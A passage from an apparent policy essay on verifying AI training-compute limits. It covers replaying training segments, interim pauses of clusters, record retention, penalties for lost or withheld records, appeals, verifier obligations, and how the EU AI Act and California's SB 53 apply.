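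The burden of proof may also shift. In compute accounting, the data centre bears it, which is reasonable because the operator alone holds most of the records. The verifier should still have to prove any finding of deception.

The 2025 draft treaty goes further by assuming that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to create superintelligence. Investigators don't have to prove a motive, but they still have to prove that the run took place and how large it was. A failed replay of a permitted run wouldn't be enough to trigger the assumption.

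### Limiting a cluster during the investigation

A pause costs the developer money whether or not it has cheated. Baker and colleagues assume in one estimate that an H100 costs $2 an hour. At that price, switching off the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 chips would cost $480,000 a day, or about $2.8 million for the 5.8 days that two further replays would take. This doesn't include the cost of disappointing customers.

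Let p be the probability that a violation is still going on, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the pause. The pause is worthwhile on average if

pH > C.

At a probability of 16%, the harm has to be more than six times the cost to justify a pause. But if the forbidden run has already finished, pausing the cluster does little good, and restricting the use of the resulting model would make more sense. A pause also affects only declared clusters, so it can't stop training on chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

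Milder measures may be enough. The verifier could forbid the prover to delete files or remove hardware. It could also limit the connections between chips, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends for ordinary verification. In the paper's example, chips are divided into groups of 128, with fast links within each group but outside connections only fast enough for text. The developer could still answer customers' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model across several groups. It could still do smaller training runs within one group.

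Interim measures also need an end date. Under the 2025 draft treaty, the technical body can pause a training run until it considers the run safe, so a pause could last indefinitely. The draft has a better rule for urgent changes to the compute limits. The Director-General can make them immediately, but they lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Applying that rule to pauses would prevent a verifier from keeping a competitor's cluster switched off by never finishing its investigation.

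### How long to keep records

Proposals differ on how long the prover should keep its records. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover might need to store sensitive data for only a few days if no discrepancy appears. Cankaya wants verifiers to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, because a cheating prover would then have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet.

How long to keep a record depends on its type. The prover should keep training records until the audit and any appeal are over. A few days would be far too short, since replaying 50 segments of the hypothetical run takes the trusted cluster 145 days. Hashes take almost no space, so both sides can keep them permanently.

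The main argument for storing data only briefly is privacy. Customers' prompts may contain medical data or state secrets, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to store them at all. Cost is a weaker argument because, according to Baker and colleagues, storing this data would cost only about 0.01% as much as processing it. They suggest that large customers could keep their own records, or that the verifier could choose a random sample of hashes and the prover would keep only the data behind those. But if the prover learns which hashes were chosen before it finishes working, it might adapt its later work accordingly.

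The duty to preserve evidence after a failed check should cover hardware as well as files. The 2025 draft treaty would forbid states from destroying AI chips, even broken ones, without supervision. The rule is meant to prevent hidden stockpiles, but it would also preserve a defective chip that might explain a failed replay.

### Deadlines and staged access

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments: when the prover carries out the rules, when it commits to a record, when the verifier checks the record, and when enforcement follows. Verifiers usually want short gaps between them so that a violation doesn't continue for long, while provers may prefer to withhold sensitive data for a time.

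Deadlines should reflect how long each task takes. A developer can produce an existing file within hours, but may need days to reconstruct which version of a custom kernel it used, and a replay takes 2.9 days regardless of the deadline. Baker and colleagues doubt that saving a few hours is worth much if the political discussions take days. The exception is evidence that can disappear quickly, such as the contents of a chip's memory, for which even 24 hours may be too long.

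The verifier needs deadlines as well. After each stage, it should have to close the case or state in writing which condition for the next stage has been met. Otherwise an honest developer might remain under suspicion for years and have to keep all its files.

Access should expand in the same order. The prover would first answer questions, then supply more records to the trusted cluster, then allow tests that reveal more than a yes or no, and only then let people read code or interview staff. Each stage should cover only the segments, machines and employees connected to the unexplained failure.

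### Is a refusal or a lost record a violation in itself?

A rule against missing records is necessary because a cheat could otherwise destroy the evidence. Let L be the penalty for a proven violation, p the chance that a record would prove it, and M the penalty for not producing the record. A cheat gains from deleting the record if

M < pL.

If the record would almost certainly prove the violation, M has to be nearly as large as L. This supports Cankaya's strict rule on missing records. Under that rule, investigators also don't have to prove what the missing record contained, which may be impossible.

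The objection to the strict rule is that it also punishes honest developers who lose files. If a developer accidentally loses one record in 1,000, an audit of 50 segments has about a 5% chance of including one whose record is lost, and the developer would then face almost the same penalty as a proven cheat. Data protection law may also oblige a company to delete something that the verifier wants. Large companies can afford better storage than small ones, so the rule could favour them.

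A scheme can reduce this conflict by requiring two copies in separate places. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of being lost and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is one in a million. A strict rule is then much fairer, although a faulty program could still delete both copies.

The scheme could also make the consequence depend on how much compute the missing record might conceal. One segment of the hypothetical run represents 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.1% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but a whole run of that size would need approval under the 2025 draft treaty. The verifier could count the segment as unverified compute and act when the unverified total becomes significant.

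A refusal is different because the prover still has the record but withholds it. Baker and colleagues describe two ways to treat non-cooperation. The verifier could presume that the prover has broken the underlying rule, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the rules could make non-cooperation a separate procedural violation. The second is easier to defend because it punishes only what the verifier can prove.

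A prover may have good reason to refuse a verifier's request. For example, the verifier might ask for code unrelated to the failed check in order to steal it. The scheme should let the prover challenge a request before someone other than the verifier. During the challenge, both sides should lock the disputed record in a sealed store. If the prover loses and still refuses, the refusal should count as a violation.

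### Decisions, replies and appeals

The people who run the technical checks should establish what happened, and a separate authority should decide what follows, including any penalties. If the checkers also decided on penalties, they would have an interest in defending their own results, and rival states would suspect them of political motives. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, particularly when a verification device can also switch off chips. A single party with that power could invent a fault and disable a competitor's cluster.

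The prover should be able to reply to the evidence before the verifier makes a finding. To do so, it needs the verifier's settings, software versions and test results, and a list of the chips that ran the replay. Without these, an honest developer couldn't show that the verifier had used the wrong kernel.

When a dispute concerns hardware, both sides need to examine it together. If one side tests a suspicious chip alone, the other may fear tampering. Harack and colleagues propose a facility for joint examination, because taking turns testing the hardware doesn't remove this fear.

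If an appeal disputes technical facts, people who weren't involved in the first decision should repeat the replay on a different cluster. An appeal about what a rule means, such as whether fine-tuning counts as part of the original run, needs to go to a court or arbitrators. Penalties can wait until the appeal is decided, but orders to preserve evidence must apply in the meantime because the evidence may otherwise be lost.

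### Repeated and unresolved faults

A single unexplained failure may be due to chance, so a scheme has to set the number of failures that triggers a closer investigation. That number should depend on how often honest segments fail. If 0.1% fail, an audit of 300 honest segments has about a 0.4% chance of three or more failures, so three would justify an investigation. If 1.1% fail, the highest rate in *OVIG*'s tests, the chance is about 64%, and the same rule would put most honest developers under investigation.

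Failures that share a cause, such as a defective GPU, should count as one failure, but the developer should have to repair or replace the GPU. If the same fault recurs after the developer has reported fixing it, negligence and deception both become more plausible explanations.

When investigators can't determine a cause, the scheme shouldn't penalize the developer for deception, but it should keep the failure on record. The verifier could audit the developer's next runs more closely for a fixed period and reopen the case if new evidence appears. If nothing further happens in that time, the extra audits should end. A permanent mark would gradually put every large developer under suspicion, because large training runs will always have some faults.

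### What the verifier owes the prover

Under the 2025 draft treaty, inspectors must protect the inspected state's secrets and report only what matters for the agreement. But the technical body must pass everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, unfiltered to the United States and China. A third country that admits inspectors would have to assume that both governments will see whatever the technical body learns. The rule gives the two most powerful members confidence in the system but leaves the others less protected. It would be safer to share the tests and verdicts with every member and leave the underlying data in the inspected facility.

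Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing on which questions the verifier may ask employees, so that it can't use interviews to extract trade secrets. The verifier should pay any whistleblower rewards only after independent evidence confirms the allegation, because the money could otherwise encourage false accusations.

The verifier should also publish how often its checks go wrong. The number of false alarms isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much training was missed or how long the alarms lasted. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor that missed all the hidden training raised fewer false alarms than the working one. Another monitor raised only four separate alarms during the idle time, which might look acceptable, but it was in alarm for almost all of that time.

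A useful report would include the number of false alarms, the share of time spent in alarm and the share of planted violations that the check detected. The planted violations should stay secret so that provers can't prepare for them.

If the verifier's equipment caused a failure, the verifier should withdraw the result as publicly as it announced it and pay for the developer's lost time. Otherwise, it will have little reason to test its equipment before accusing someone.

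### Domestic regulators and rival states

Within one country, a regulator can order a developer to keep records, fine it for refusing and ask a court to enforce the fine. The developer can't veto an inspection, and an independent judge can correct the regulator's mistakes. Most of the rules above could go into a law or licence conditions.

Rival states have no such judge. Under the 2025 draft treaty, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort alongside the technical body and reach their own conclusions. A finding of technical error would help only if both governments believed it. An agreement between rivals therefore benefits more from joint tests and private consultations than from a long list of penalties.

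Interim limits are also weaker between states. Harack and colleagues note that a state leaving an agreement might seize hardware on its territory, so an international order to keep a cluster switched off works only as long as the host government cooperates. Putting some of the chips in a neutral country would reduce this risk, but states may not want to depend on another country for computing power.

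An international agreement would still need domestic law to implement it, because a treaty between governments doesn't automatically oblige a private company to hand over its checkpoints. For example, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply.

### What current law allows

Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, requires developers to have their training replayed or provides a procedure for deciding whether a failed replay resulted from error or deception.

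The EU's AI Act includes a form of escalation. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market.

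Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules. These fines also apply to developers that withhold requested information, supply misleading information or deny access to the model, so EU law already treats some refusals as violations in themselves. A developer can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

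These powers would cover only part of a replay scheme. The Commission can ask for training records that exist, but the Act doesn't require developers to save checkpoints in a form that someone could replay. It is also unclear whether access to a model includes the right to repeat parts of its training. None of these articles lets the Commission switch off a cluster during an investigation. The requirement of intent or negligence would protect a developer whose chip made an undetectable error, but the Act doesn't say how to recognise such a case.

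SB 53 relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. It doesn't require an independent audit of training compute. Companies could agree to replay in a voluntary accord, but the verifier would have no legal power over a company that later refused.
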